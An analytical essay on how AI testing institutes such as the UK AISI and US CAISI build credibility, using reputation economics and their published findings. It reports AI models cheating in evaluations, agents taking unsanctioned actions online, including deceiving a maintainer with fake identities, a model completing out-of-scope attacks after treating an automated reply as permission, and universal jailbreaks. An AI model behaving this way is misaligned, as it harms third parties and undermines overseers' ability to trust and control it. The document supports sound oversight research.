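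Wolitzky's condition for this unravelling is that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. If that holds, then with these numbers the mechanic never gets a customer once the future matters to him more than three times as much as the current job. Without that condition he may get some work, but his and his customers' gains from it shrink towards zero as he becomes more patient. He fails because he cares about his reputation. A mechanic who ignored it would do the right repair, and motorists would hire him.

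For a tester, the clean result corresponds to the new engine, since a lax tester gives one to every model. After ten passes, a failure would raise the public's estimate of the probability that the tester is strict from 10% to 100%, whether or not the eleventh model deserved to fail. If the public suspects that the tester failed a sound model to look tough, the failure still shows that the tester doesn't pass everything, but no longer shows that the verdict had anything to do with the model. A tester that failed one model in five at random would fail the same proportion of models as the strict tester, but its clean results would be worthless.

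*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) gives two main conditions under which reputation does harm: customers can stay away, and every action that would attract them may also look like a sign of a bad type. Voluntary AI testing seems to meet both, because developers can withhold their models and an honest tester will often give clean results, which also make it look lax.

But AI testing differs from the mechanic example in important ways. A few AI developers bring model after model, while each motorist comes only once, and Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable when everyone involved has long-run objectives. A tester can also publish evidence that lets other researchers check a failure, while motorists never learn whether a repair was necessary. And Ely and colleagues find that the problem goes away if the mechanic is likely enough to be someone who does the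 right repair regardless of his reputation. When both incorruptible and dishonest mechanics are rare, the incorruptible ones have to be far more common. A testing institute with professional staff and fixed rules might meet that condition, though it would have to persuade the public that it did.

So complete unravelling seems unlikely, but the temptation remains, and it is greatest for a tester with a long run of passes and a sceptical audience. Looking only at recent results does not solve the problem either. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines motorists who can see only the latest repairs. The problem remains if they see many repairs, and it disappears if they see very few, but only because they then learn too little from the record to change their decisions.

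### Certifiers that follow public opinion

A tester may also avoid failing a model for fear of being wrong. Suppose the public thinks a respected developer's model is 95% likely to be acceptable, and the tester's methods give the right answer 80% of the time. If those methods indicate a fault, the tester should still think the model 83% likely to be acceptable. Publishing a failure would therefore probably be an embarrassing mistake.

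*Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry* (Mariano, 2012) models how this fear affects credit rating agencies. Some agencies have precise private information about a firm, others have noisy information, and investors do not know which kind an agency has. An agency with precise information reports what it finds, but one with noisy information may ignore its own findings and issue the rating everybody expects, to avoid looking incompetent. No agency in the model takes bribes or has a conflict of interest, so making a tester independent of the firms it tests would not remove this motive.

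Her earlier version, *Conformity and Competition in Financial Certification* (Mariano, 2007), finds two thresholds for how likely the public thinks a project is to be good. A certifier with noisy information always approves projects above the upper threshold and always rejects those below the lower one. The lower threshold is above 50%, so the certifier rejects some projects even when the public thinks they are slightly more likely to be good than bad and its own evidence favours them. A rejected project never goes ahead, so nobody finds out whether the rejection was a mistake. Among certifiers with noisy information, those with better reputations reject more, because they have more to lose from a visible error. A high failure rate may therefore reflect caution rather than skill.

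That second result only partly applies to AI. The British and American institutes cannot stop a release, so an AI model that gets a bad result usually still reaches users and attackers, who will soon find out more about it. This makes a false alarm riskier for the tester than it is in Mariano's model. But if the developer changes the AI model before launch, outsiders may never learn whether the original had a fault.

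Conformity applies more directly. A conforming tester would fail distrusted firms and pass trusted ones, the same pattern as political bias, even if no official asked for it. The public again learns most from failures it did not expect.

Even unexpected failures need some care in interpretation if testers compete. In her later paper, Mariano finds that an agency that fears replacement contradicts public opinion more often, to pretend it has precise information, and its ratings become less accurate. It may also give more good ratings, because a firm with a bad one would seek a second opinion, which would give a rival a chance to prove itself.

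### Other ways to show that a tester is strict

Public failures do a tester some harm, because the firms it depends on can read its record too. The economist Hubbard studied a market for expert services in which customers responded to firms' failure rates and were sceptical even about the firms they chose. A public failure is also evidence that the tester can find faults and that it will publish them. A tester could avoid part of the harm if it could prove its strictness some other way, but it would still have to show both.

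A tester shows most directly that it can find faults by finding planted ones. *AuditBench (2026)* provides 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Some of the models readily confessed when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the developers trained the models to resist confessing. They then measured how much each of several auditing tools helped an AI investigator find the behaviour.

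*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model (2026)* describes a smaller exercise in medicine. The researchers planted flaws in models that predict patients' outcomes, kept a sealed list of the flaws, and had an AI auditor look for problems using only queries. In eight models, they reversed the effect of one patient characteristic. The auditor found this flaw in seven of the models on all three attempts, but missed it in the eighth every time. The missed flaw changed the affected predictions less, on average, than any of the other seven did. A success rate of seven in eight would not show this, so a tester that reports how many planted flaws it finds should also report how subtle they were.

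Exercises like these measure skill, because everyone involved knows there are faults to find and nobody loses by reporting them. To measure honesty as well, someone has to plant the fault without the expert's knowledge. For *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, Schneider (2012) sent undercover customers to garages with a test vehicle. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) similarly tested repair shops with computers that all had the same minor fault. According to a trade magazine's account, *Why Customers Who 'Already Know What's Wrong' Pay More*, customers who offered a wrong diagnosis paid more than twice as much. It is hard to know how much of that was dishonesty and how much was deference to the customer, but a tester that only measured its own success rate on known faults would have discovered neither.

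A developer could help run a similar check on an AI tester by submitting a model with deliberately weakened safeguards as if it were an ordinary release candidate. A government inspector who knew about the fault could then see whether it appeared in the tester's report. This would be awkward to arrange and would use scarce testing time, but it would test every step from getting access to the model to disclosing the result.

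A second team can estimate how many faults the first team missed by repeating the test, without planting any. Suppose two teams examine the same model separately and each finds 20 faults, with ten in common. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, so it probably finds about half of all the faults there are, which puts the total at around 40. Together the teams have found 30, so about ten remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the real total is probably higher. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat used similar second visits. The second team should not see the first team's verdict, because it may be tempted to agree with it.

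Published methods let other experts judge whether a test could have found a fault, but testers keep some details secret to prevent the tests from being gamed. As a partial solution, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every audit report state its scope, reasoning and level of assurance on a scale from one to four. At level one, which the paper's authors consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level four, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the authors think levels three and four are not yet feasible. A reader who saw "level one" beside a clean result would at least know that the tester had relied heavily on the company's word.

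Counts of faults found and fixed address the problem of private repair. In the running example, a strict tester could announce that two of its last ten models had failed at first and passed after repairs. If people believed the announcement, it would help the tester's reputation as much as two public failures would, and harm the developers less. But a lax tester could make the same announcement, or count dozens of trivial faults. Calvert's work suggests why confirmation from the developers would help a good deal. A developer would rather not admit that its model had a serious fault, so its admission is persuasive.

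A tester that says in advance what counts as failing cannot easily change the threshold later to spare a favoured developer or be needlessly tough on another. This protection is incomplete if the tester can still choose which models to test and which results to publish. It could close that gap by announcing each test beforehand and promising to publish the result, whatever it is, by a set date. It might have to leave out details for security reasons, but not the fact that the model had failed.

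A tester probably doesn't need to fail models publicly to show that it can find faults, because planted faults and repeat tests show this better. A pass or fail on a real model is only one observation, and outsiders often don't know the right answer. Willingness to publish unwelcome results is much harder to show in any other way, since a promise to publish everything is untested until such a result arrives. The main alternative is for a trusted outsider to inspect the tester's private files and report whether its public statements match them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" for private firms, modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors. A parliamentary committee or national audit office could do similar work for a government institute. The public would then have to trust the inspector, but the inspector, unlike the tester, would not depend on AI developers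 for access to their models.

### Which failures count for most

A published failure is stronger evidence that a tester is strict when a lax tester would have been less likely to publish it. The table assumes that 20% of a strict tester's tests for each kind of failure lead to a published failure. The rates for the lax tester are guesses, and only their order matters. As before, the public initially thinks the tester is equally likely to be strict or lax.

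| Published failure | How often a lax tester would publish one | Chance that the tester is strict after one such failure |
|---|---|---|
| Named domestic model, tested before release | 1% | 95% |
| Named domestic model, tested after release | 5% | 80% |
| Unnamed model | 10% | 67% |
| Named model from a firm that the government distrusts | 20% | 50% |

Naming the model makes the biggest difference to what a published failure shows about the tester. The developer has a reason to complain, so the tester takes a risk by publishing, and other researchers can try to repeat the result. If the model isn't named, the tester risks little, outsiders have nothing to check, and suspicion falls on every developer in the sample, including those whose models passed. Unnamed results can still show that a kind of fault exists, and a tester that would lose access by naming models might reasonably publish them.

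A published failure is more convincing if it comes from a test before release, because the tester risks losing access to the next unreleased model by publishing it. But the version tested may no longer exist by the time the failure is published, which makes the finding harder to confirm. The most convincing failure would therefore come from a test before release, be published at launch, and concern a fault still present in the released model. That failure is also the most useful to attackers, so the tester may have to describe the fault in general terms and withhold the details until the developer has fixed it.

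Publishing a failure shows the tester's willingness to do so whether or not consequences follow, such as a delayed launch or a lost contract, so the consequences matter less for judging the tester. They help mainly by giving the developer a strong reason to challenge a mistaken verdict. If a developer with a lot to lose cannot find anything wrong with the test, the verdict is probably sound. But higher stakes also give the developer more reason to press the tester for a clean result beforehand, so a tester whose verdicts have serious consequences may publish fewer failures even if it finds just as many faults.

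## What the British and American institutes have published against models

By December 2026, AISI had published adverse findings about named models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at least one of which came from a pre-release test. CAISI had mainly targeted Chinese models. None of the reports described below says that a named model fell short of a pass mark or that its developer should not release it.

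The British record is good evidence that AISI will publish news that developers dislike. But many of AISI's findings are about how powerful a model is, and a developer may not mind a government saying that its model is powerful.

### Unnamed models, 2024 to 2025

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, covering safeguards and cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities. It identified the five models only by colours such as Red and Purple, so readers could compare them but could not tell which company's model had done badly. Later that year the institute began naming models. AISI's list of its posts includes joint evaluations with its American counterpart of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November, and OpenAI's o1, in December, both described as pre-deployment tests.

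AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, returned to reporting aggregate results. It draws on two years of tests and states that it is not meant to compare particular models or developers. Its main adverse finding is that AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets past the safeguards for a whole range of harmful requests, for every system it tested. With such a jailbreak, a model answered almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

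According to the report, an expert needed ten minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness in one system. Attacking another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI doesn't name either system.

DSIT, the department that houses AISI, presented this gap as progress. Its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, and Computer Weekly ran a similar headline, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But AISI did not say whether the same company made the two leading systems it compared. If different companies made them, part of the gap is a difference between developers, not an improvement over time. AISI also reports that some very recent systems still gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks.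 A developer with weak safeguards could therefore share credit for the progress, and outsiders could not tell that it had contributed none.

### Named American models in 2026

AISI named its subjects much more often in 2026. In April it reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that this was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's conclusion that the model "can exploit systems with weak security posture". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI read this as a sign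 that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Both models carried out attacks that the testers had asked for, so the findings show capability rather than misconduct.

The July report was about misconduct. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope. An automated monitor looked for it in transcripts of cyber tests, and every model had tried it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

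| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI treats such rates as lower bounds because its monitor misses some cases. When the testers later asked the models about what they had done, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

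In August AISI also reported on its own testing. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test that it ran 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but wrote that several cases had come close to causing it.

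Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The gap between the models is probably less solid than it looks, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used.

AISI's own mistakes contributed to the incident. It had given the agents open internet access and, as was usual in such tests, had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had no monitoring designed for real-time use. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the task. The institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. OpenAI pointed out in its account that nobody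 had explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do online. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that, with no network restrictions and the filters off, the attacks did not surprise him at all.

AISI also had an earlier warning. Its cheating study, published on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, describes a model so persistent in an accidentally impossible test that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. AISI tightened its own security after that episode but left internet access open in the later test, where the danger was to other people.

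AISI's reputation depends on careful testing, and admitting all this put that reputation at risk, so the report is some evidence of candour. It would be stronger evidence if AISI could easily have kept quiet, but a maintainer had already seen and rejected the malicious code, and AISI had to contact GitHub, the platform that hosted it, to clear up what the agents had left. A less honest institute might also have decided it was safer to publish first.

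The incident prompted AISI to build simulations in which a model could attempt the same kind of attack without reaching anything real. AISI ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in them before the model's public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of the model's runs ended in a completed attack on out-of-scope software, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits plainer. Unlike the older models, it often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

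This result is awkward for OpenAI, whose *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two findings could both be true, because OpenAI was summarising all its evaluations, while AISI had deliberately recreated a situation in which an earlier model had misbehaved, with the filters off. But a customer who read only OpenAI's summary would not have known that the new model did between four and five times worse on one serious kind of violation. AISI's main reservation was that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation.

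The "Zero Energy" test, published on 1 December, again measured capability. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

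AISI had made a mistake here too. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes its admission that a configuration error had given the models more access to internal systems than it intended, though no passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits: the network was small, one of the standard Windows protections was off, and no human defenders were watching. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That may be right about the models' skill in general, but the configuration error makes the test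 weaker evidence than AISI intended of their ability to break in from outside.

Three of AISI's cyber reports since July have disclosed a configuration error. A tester that only wanted to look strong would have left out these disclosures. But the errors also give a developer fair grounds to question an adverse finding, so AISI would need to make fewer of them if it wanted its results to support a decision to hold back a model.

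### CAISI on Chinese and American models

CAISI names the models it evaluates and publishes detailed scores. The best-known evaluation is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), which compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

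These are serious findings, and other researchers can download the models and try to repeat them. But the announcement opens with political claims from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who described the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", declared that "American AI dominates", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. The test results didn't require that language, and a foreign reader could reasonably wonder whether the department would have published the results if DeepSeek had done well.

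The later reports are more even-handed. In December 2025 CAISI described Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release, but said it trailed the leading American models and was heavily censored in Chinese. K2 Thinking's scores are better than that summary suggests. It beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of the eight benchmarks, and beat every other model in the comparison on one mathematics competition.

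CAISI (2026) then put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, although DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check its own set-up. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas its 2025 report had criticised DeepSeek's models as more expensive. Readers may expect an American institute to favour American models, so this praise does more for CAISI's credibility than another criticism would have.

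British results give the eight-month figure some support. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, on cyber tasks alone, two Chinese models, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a lag of six to ten months in tests during 2025. The British and American institutes tested different skills, but AISI, which is not responsible for promoting American AI, also found a lag of several months.

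In July 2026 the institutes jointly tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. On a set of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the top American models achieved it on an average of 20. NIST also criticised Kimi K3's safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work.

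The same report contains no comparable finding on American safeguards, because the testers had switched them off to measure the models' full ability. That is a sensible way to compare capability, but because the report includes an adverse finding on Kimi K3's safeguards, a reader could easily think that the American safeguards had been tested and had passed.

All four of these evaluations use American models as a baseline for comparison. They report the American models' scores, including the 8% of malicious requests that those models answered, but do not focus on their faults. CAISI's work has not been limited to Chinese models. Its research blog published Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, and under its earlier name the centre took part in the 2024 evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Those joint reports show that an American government tester can put its name to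 an assessment of an American model, but they date from the previous administration and are weak evidence of what CAISI would publish now.

The most severe American action against domestic models came in June 2026, when the government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post by qiaeru.com, describes this as Washington "pulling the plug" and says the model returned in July with the government involved. It is unclear whether CAISI's tests played any part, since a government might impose such a restriction because of a private test, an intelligence assessment or the developer's own warnings.

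The restriction shows that the US government will act against an American developer. But no published test supports it, so it isn't evidence of how strict CAISI is and should not count as a case of CAISI failing a model.

### Standards and consequences

The table lists the main findings since September 2025. A dash means that the accounts cited here mention no response from the developer.

| Published | Model | Publisher | Finding | Stated standard | What the developer did |
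|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI | Much easier to jailbreak and hijack than US models | None; compared with US models | – |
| Dec 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Behind leading US models; censored in Chinese | None; compared with US models | – |
| Dec 2025 | Unnamed systems | AISI | Universal jailbreak found for every one | None | Several companies added safeguards over the two years |
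| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Can exploit weakly defended systems | None | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | AISI | Among the strongest tested on cyber tasks | None | – |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About eight months behind the US frontier | None; compared with US models | – |
| July 2026 | Three OpenAI and two Anthropic models, named | AISI | All attempted to cheat | Rules of each task | – |
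| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | Weaker than US models; safeguards did not stop offensive work | None; compared with US models | – |
| Aug 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Scope of the test | Both developers worked with AISI on the investigation |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Simulated out-of-scope attacks in 29.2% of runs | Scope of the test | Had already released the model, with safeguards |
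| Dec 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Solved "Zero Energy" in every completed run | None | OpenAI pointed to tighter safeguards in the released version |

A test's scope is a kind of standard, and a model that attacks something outside it has broken a rule. The GPT-6 Astra result is therefore the closest thing to a failure verdict in the table. But AISI had not announced how often a model could break the rule and still be acceptable, so readers cannot tell from the published result whether GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3% of runs was tolerable or whether GPT-6 Astra's 29.2% was too high. If AISI had set a limit beforehand, even a generous one, the same experiment would have produced a verdict.

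OpenAI does have a threshold. It classes both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (2026) presents AISI's December results as support for that classification. Crossing the threshold triggers tighter controls but does not by itself stop a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public without its most advanced cyber abilities. The company wrote the standard, judged that the models had crossed it and decided what to do next, and AISI supplied supporting evidence later.

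AISI appears comfortable with this division of labour. DSIT stressed that the Trends Report was not meant to recommend policy, and the minister responsible for AI described the institute's work as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them before wide use. Faults fixed this way do not appear as failures on a model's public record.

Judged by how visible a failure is, the September finding about GPT-6 Astra scores highest. It names a model, concerns a developer on whose cooperation AISI depends, and comes from a test before release. (GPT-6 Astra is American, so AISI was not criticising a domestic developer, but the firm's power to withhold its next model creates much the same pressure.)

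The timing was less impressive, since AISI published its results more than three weeks after the launch. It was quicker with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, and AISI published the results on 1 December. In both cases people could use the model before they could read the government's findings.

### When every model breaks

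AISI's finding that it can break every model's safeguards cannot help anyone choose between developers, because AISI would have broken them whether they were good or bad. The finding does show that AISI's attackers are skilled and that governments should not rely on safeguards alone.

Models do differ in how much effort it takes to break their safeguards. Seven hours of expert work is a much greater obstacle for a would-be criminal than ten minutes with a known trick, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours. The difference seems to depend on developers' choices. Across the models that AISI examined in a public attack competition, general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and money that go into them.

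A careful developer might want public credit for strong safeguards, but AISI published its comparison without names. The developer whose safeguards lasted seven hours could not cite the result, and the one whose safeguards lasted ten minutes faced no public embarrassment. AISI may have withheld the names to secure developers' cooperation or to avoid directing attackers to the weakest model. Either way, anonymity removed much of the selfish reason for developers to welcome a strict tester. CAISI's jailbreak result for DeepSeek names the firms but pools the American models into one figure, so customers cannot use it to tell whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safer.

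The cheating study found that every model cheated, but its named rates can still help a customer choose between them. The average rate was 12.7% for OpenAI's three models and 8.4% for Anthropic's two. With 475 runs each, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, though repeated attempts at the same tasks are not fully independent.

Customers should still be slow to conclude that Anthropic's models are better behaved. In the incident that AISI reported a month later, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 was a newer model in a different situation, and the ranking of the two companies reversed. One test is not enough to rank developers in general, and a developer that quotes only the test where it did better would mislead its customers.

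### The clean results

AISI's reports also contain reassuring statements, usually among worrying ones. The Trends Report records no evidence that models had tried, without prompting, to copy themselves or to underperform deliberately in tests ("sandbagging"). In the August incident, no agent tried to break out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in, or to attack AISI's own systems. In the September simulations, GPT-5.5 never completed an out-of-scope attack, although it had tried to cheat in 11.4% of its runs in the July study.

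The GPT-5.5 result is probably the most informative of these, because the same test found the fault in two other models, which shows that it can detect it. The statement about sandbagging is weaker. AISI found that its detection methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task, partly because honest mistakes look much like deliberate ones.

AISI has also reported a clean result about its own tests. In the cheating study, it says that to the best of its knowledge no model had successfully cheated in any capability result it had published, and that staff read transcripts by hand to check. This matters because a model that cheats undetected would make every other score unreliable. AISI warns in the same study that such checks may become less effective as models improve.

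People tend to overstate reassuring results when they repeat them. Computer Weekly turned the Trends Report's narrow statement about copying and sandbagging into a claim that none of the models had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". AISI had not tested for every kind of harmful behaviour. Seven months later it saw an agent deceive real people without being told to, which would have surprised anyone who had relied on the broader claim.

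### When danger advertises the product

A developer may welcome a finding that its model is dangerous, because the same finding confirms that the model is powerful. The Zero Energy result is the clearest case. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier as suitable for complex professional and scientific work, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI then reported that the model had formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built its own tools, all abilities that a scientific customer would want. Engadget's headline described the model as "cracking" the UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours, and the article put the cost of that run at about $50.

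Claude Mythos Preview benefited from similar publicity in April. AISI warned in its report that the model could exploit weak systems, and also suggested that organisations consider using AI to improve their defences. A company that took both points seriously might buy access to the strongest model it could get. The same effect worked against Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI measured it as less dangerous than the leading American models, and their report made it look like an inferior product.

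None of this proves that a developer won customers from a danger finding, and such findings have costs. They give governments a reason to restrict a model. AISI shared the Zero Energy results with the British prime minister before he called, the day before publication, for a clear line to protect human control of AI. OpenAI evidently saw something to answer, since TRT Haber reports its reply that AISI had tested a version from before the launch and that the public version had stricter safeguards. (Diario TI reports that the company did not comment.)

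A published finding is weaker evidence that the tester is strict if a lax tester would readily have published it too. A lax tester has little to fear from publishing a finding that the developer partly welcomes. Suppose that a strict tester publishes such a finding after 20% of its tests and a lax one after 15%. One such finding then raises the chance that the tester is strict from 50% to only 57%. A failure that a strict tester would also publish after 20% of its tests, but a lax one after just 1%, would raise it to 95%.

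AISI's reports on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Zero Energy show that it can measure dangerous skills, but they are weak evidence that it would stand up to a developer. The cheating study and the September report on GPT-6 Astra are much better evidence. A customer may pay more for a model that can break into a well-defended network, but is unlikely to pay more for one that does so after being told to stay out.

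## When a developer gains from a strict tester

A developer benefits from a clean result that people believe. But a strict tester also fails models, and a developer often can't tell beforehand which result it will get. In the running example, the strict tester passes 80 models in 100, which raises public confidence in them from 80% to 95%, and fails 20, which lowers it to 20%. The average is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%

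which is where the public began. The lax tester, which passes 94 models in 100, produces the same average.

No rational audience can expect a test to change its confidence on average. If people could predict that a test would leave them more confident on average, they ought to be more confident already. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) build their theory in *Bayesian Persuasion* on this property.

The first three premises therefore don't give enough support to the fourth line of the argument, that developers gain from a tester that can fail them. If a developer's income rises in proportion to public confidence, strictness earns it nothing on average, and the test still takes up staff time and may delay the launch. A developer with more to lose from a failure than to gain from a pass does worse still. If a pass would raise sales by 10% and a failure would end them, the strict tester would cut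 expected sales by 12%.

### Customers who demand 90% confidence

Many decisions about AI are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank deploys a model, an insurer covers it, or a minister allows it in hospitals.

Suppose a bank will buy a model only if it is at least 90% confident that the model is acceptable. A pass from the strict tester raises its confidence to 95%, so the developer makes the sale whenever the model passes, which is 80% of the time. A pass from the lax tester raises it only to 81%, so the developer never makes the sale. The bank's confidence averages 80% with either tester. A failure from the strict tester lowers it to 20%, but the developer loses no sale, because the bank would not have bought at 80% either.

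A bank that wants only 75% confidence would have bought the model untested. The developer loses this customer 20% of the time with the strict tester and 6% of the time with the lax one, so it does best with no test at all. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general result, which covers both banks, is that providing information helps the sender if the audience is not already doing what the sender wants and a slight shift in its beliefs would not change its decision.

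Most developers probably sell to both kinds of customer. Let *s* be the share of a developer's business that comes from customers who need 90% confidence, and suppose the rest need 75%. Without a test, the developer keeps only the less demanding customers, a share of 1 − *s*. With the strict tester, it has an 80% chance of passing and winning every customer, but if it fails it wins none. The test is worth having if 0.8 is greater than 1 − *s*, so the demanding customers have to make up more than 20% of the business, which is the chance of failing. This threshold is probably too high, since some of the less demanding customers would stay after a failure.

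### Developers who know more than the public

The average-belief result assumes that the developer is as unsure about its model as the public is, but in practice the developer has run its own tests. The table shows how confident the public will be, on average, for each kind of model the developer might submit.

| Model submitted | After the strict test | After the lax test |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 91% | 80.1% |
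| Unacceptable | 35% | 79.4% |

A developer that knows its model is acceptable can expect to gain 11 points from the strict tester, and one that knows its model is unacceptable can expect to lose 45. With the lax tester, their expected results barely differ. An unsure developer breaks even with the strict tester if it sees an 80% chance that its model is acceptable, the same chance the public sees, and expects to gain if it is more confident. An overconfident developer will also volunteer for a strict test, and the public is better off when it does.

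A developer's private knowledge about its models better explains why it might submit a particular model than why it would support a strict institute. A developer knows most about a model just before release. When it signs an agreement covering models it has not built yet, it can rely only on a general belief that it is more careful than people think.

But the developer can decide to be more careful. Under the strict tester, turning an unacceptable model into an acceptable one raises the chance of a pass from 20% to 95%. Under the lax tester, the same work raises it only from 90% to 95%, which is hardly worth paying for. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) study sellers who choose how good to make their product. They find that a certifier gives sellers more reason to invest in quality, though quality remains lower than if buyers could see it for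 themselves.

This effect can also raise average belief, because the prospect of a test changes the models, just as private advice can. If developers repaired half of their unacceptable models in advance and the public knew it, average trust in them would rise by ten points. When developers merely know more than the public, the good ones gain only the trust that the bad ones lose.

### Why refusing a test can look bad

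A developer may also take a test because people would think worse of it for refusing. Suppose five developers know their models are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% likely to be acceptable. The public knows only the average, 70%, but a test would reveal each model's figure.

1. If nobody takes the test, the public is 70% confident in every model. The two best developers can do better by taking it.
2. The public then assumes that an untested model belongs to one of the other three, whose average is 60%. The 70% developer takes the test too.
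3. The last two average 55%, so the 60% developer also takes it. Only the worst developer stays out, and the public can tell that it is the worst.

Economists call this unravelling, and Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. If it worked for AI, developers would submit their models voluntarily, even mediocre ones, and a government would hardly need the power to compel them.

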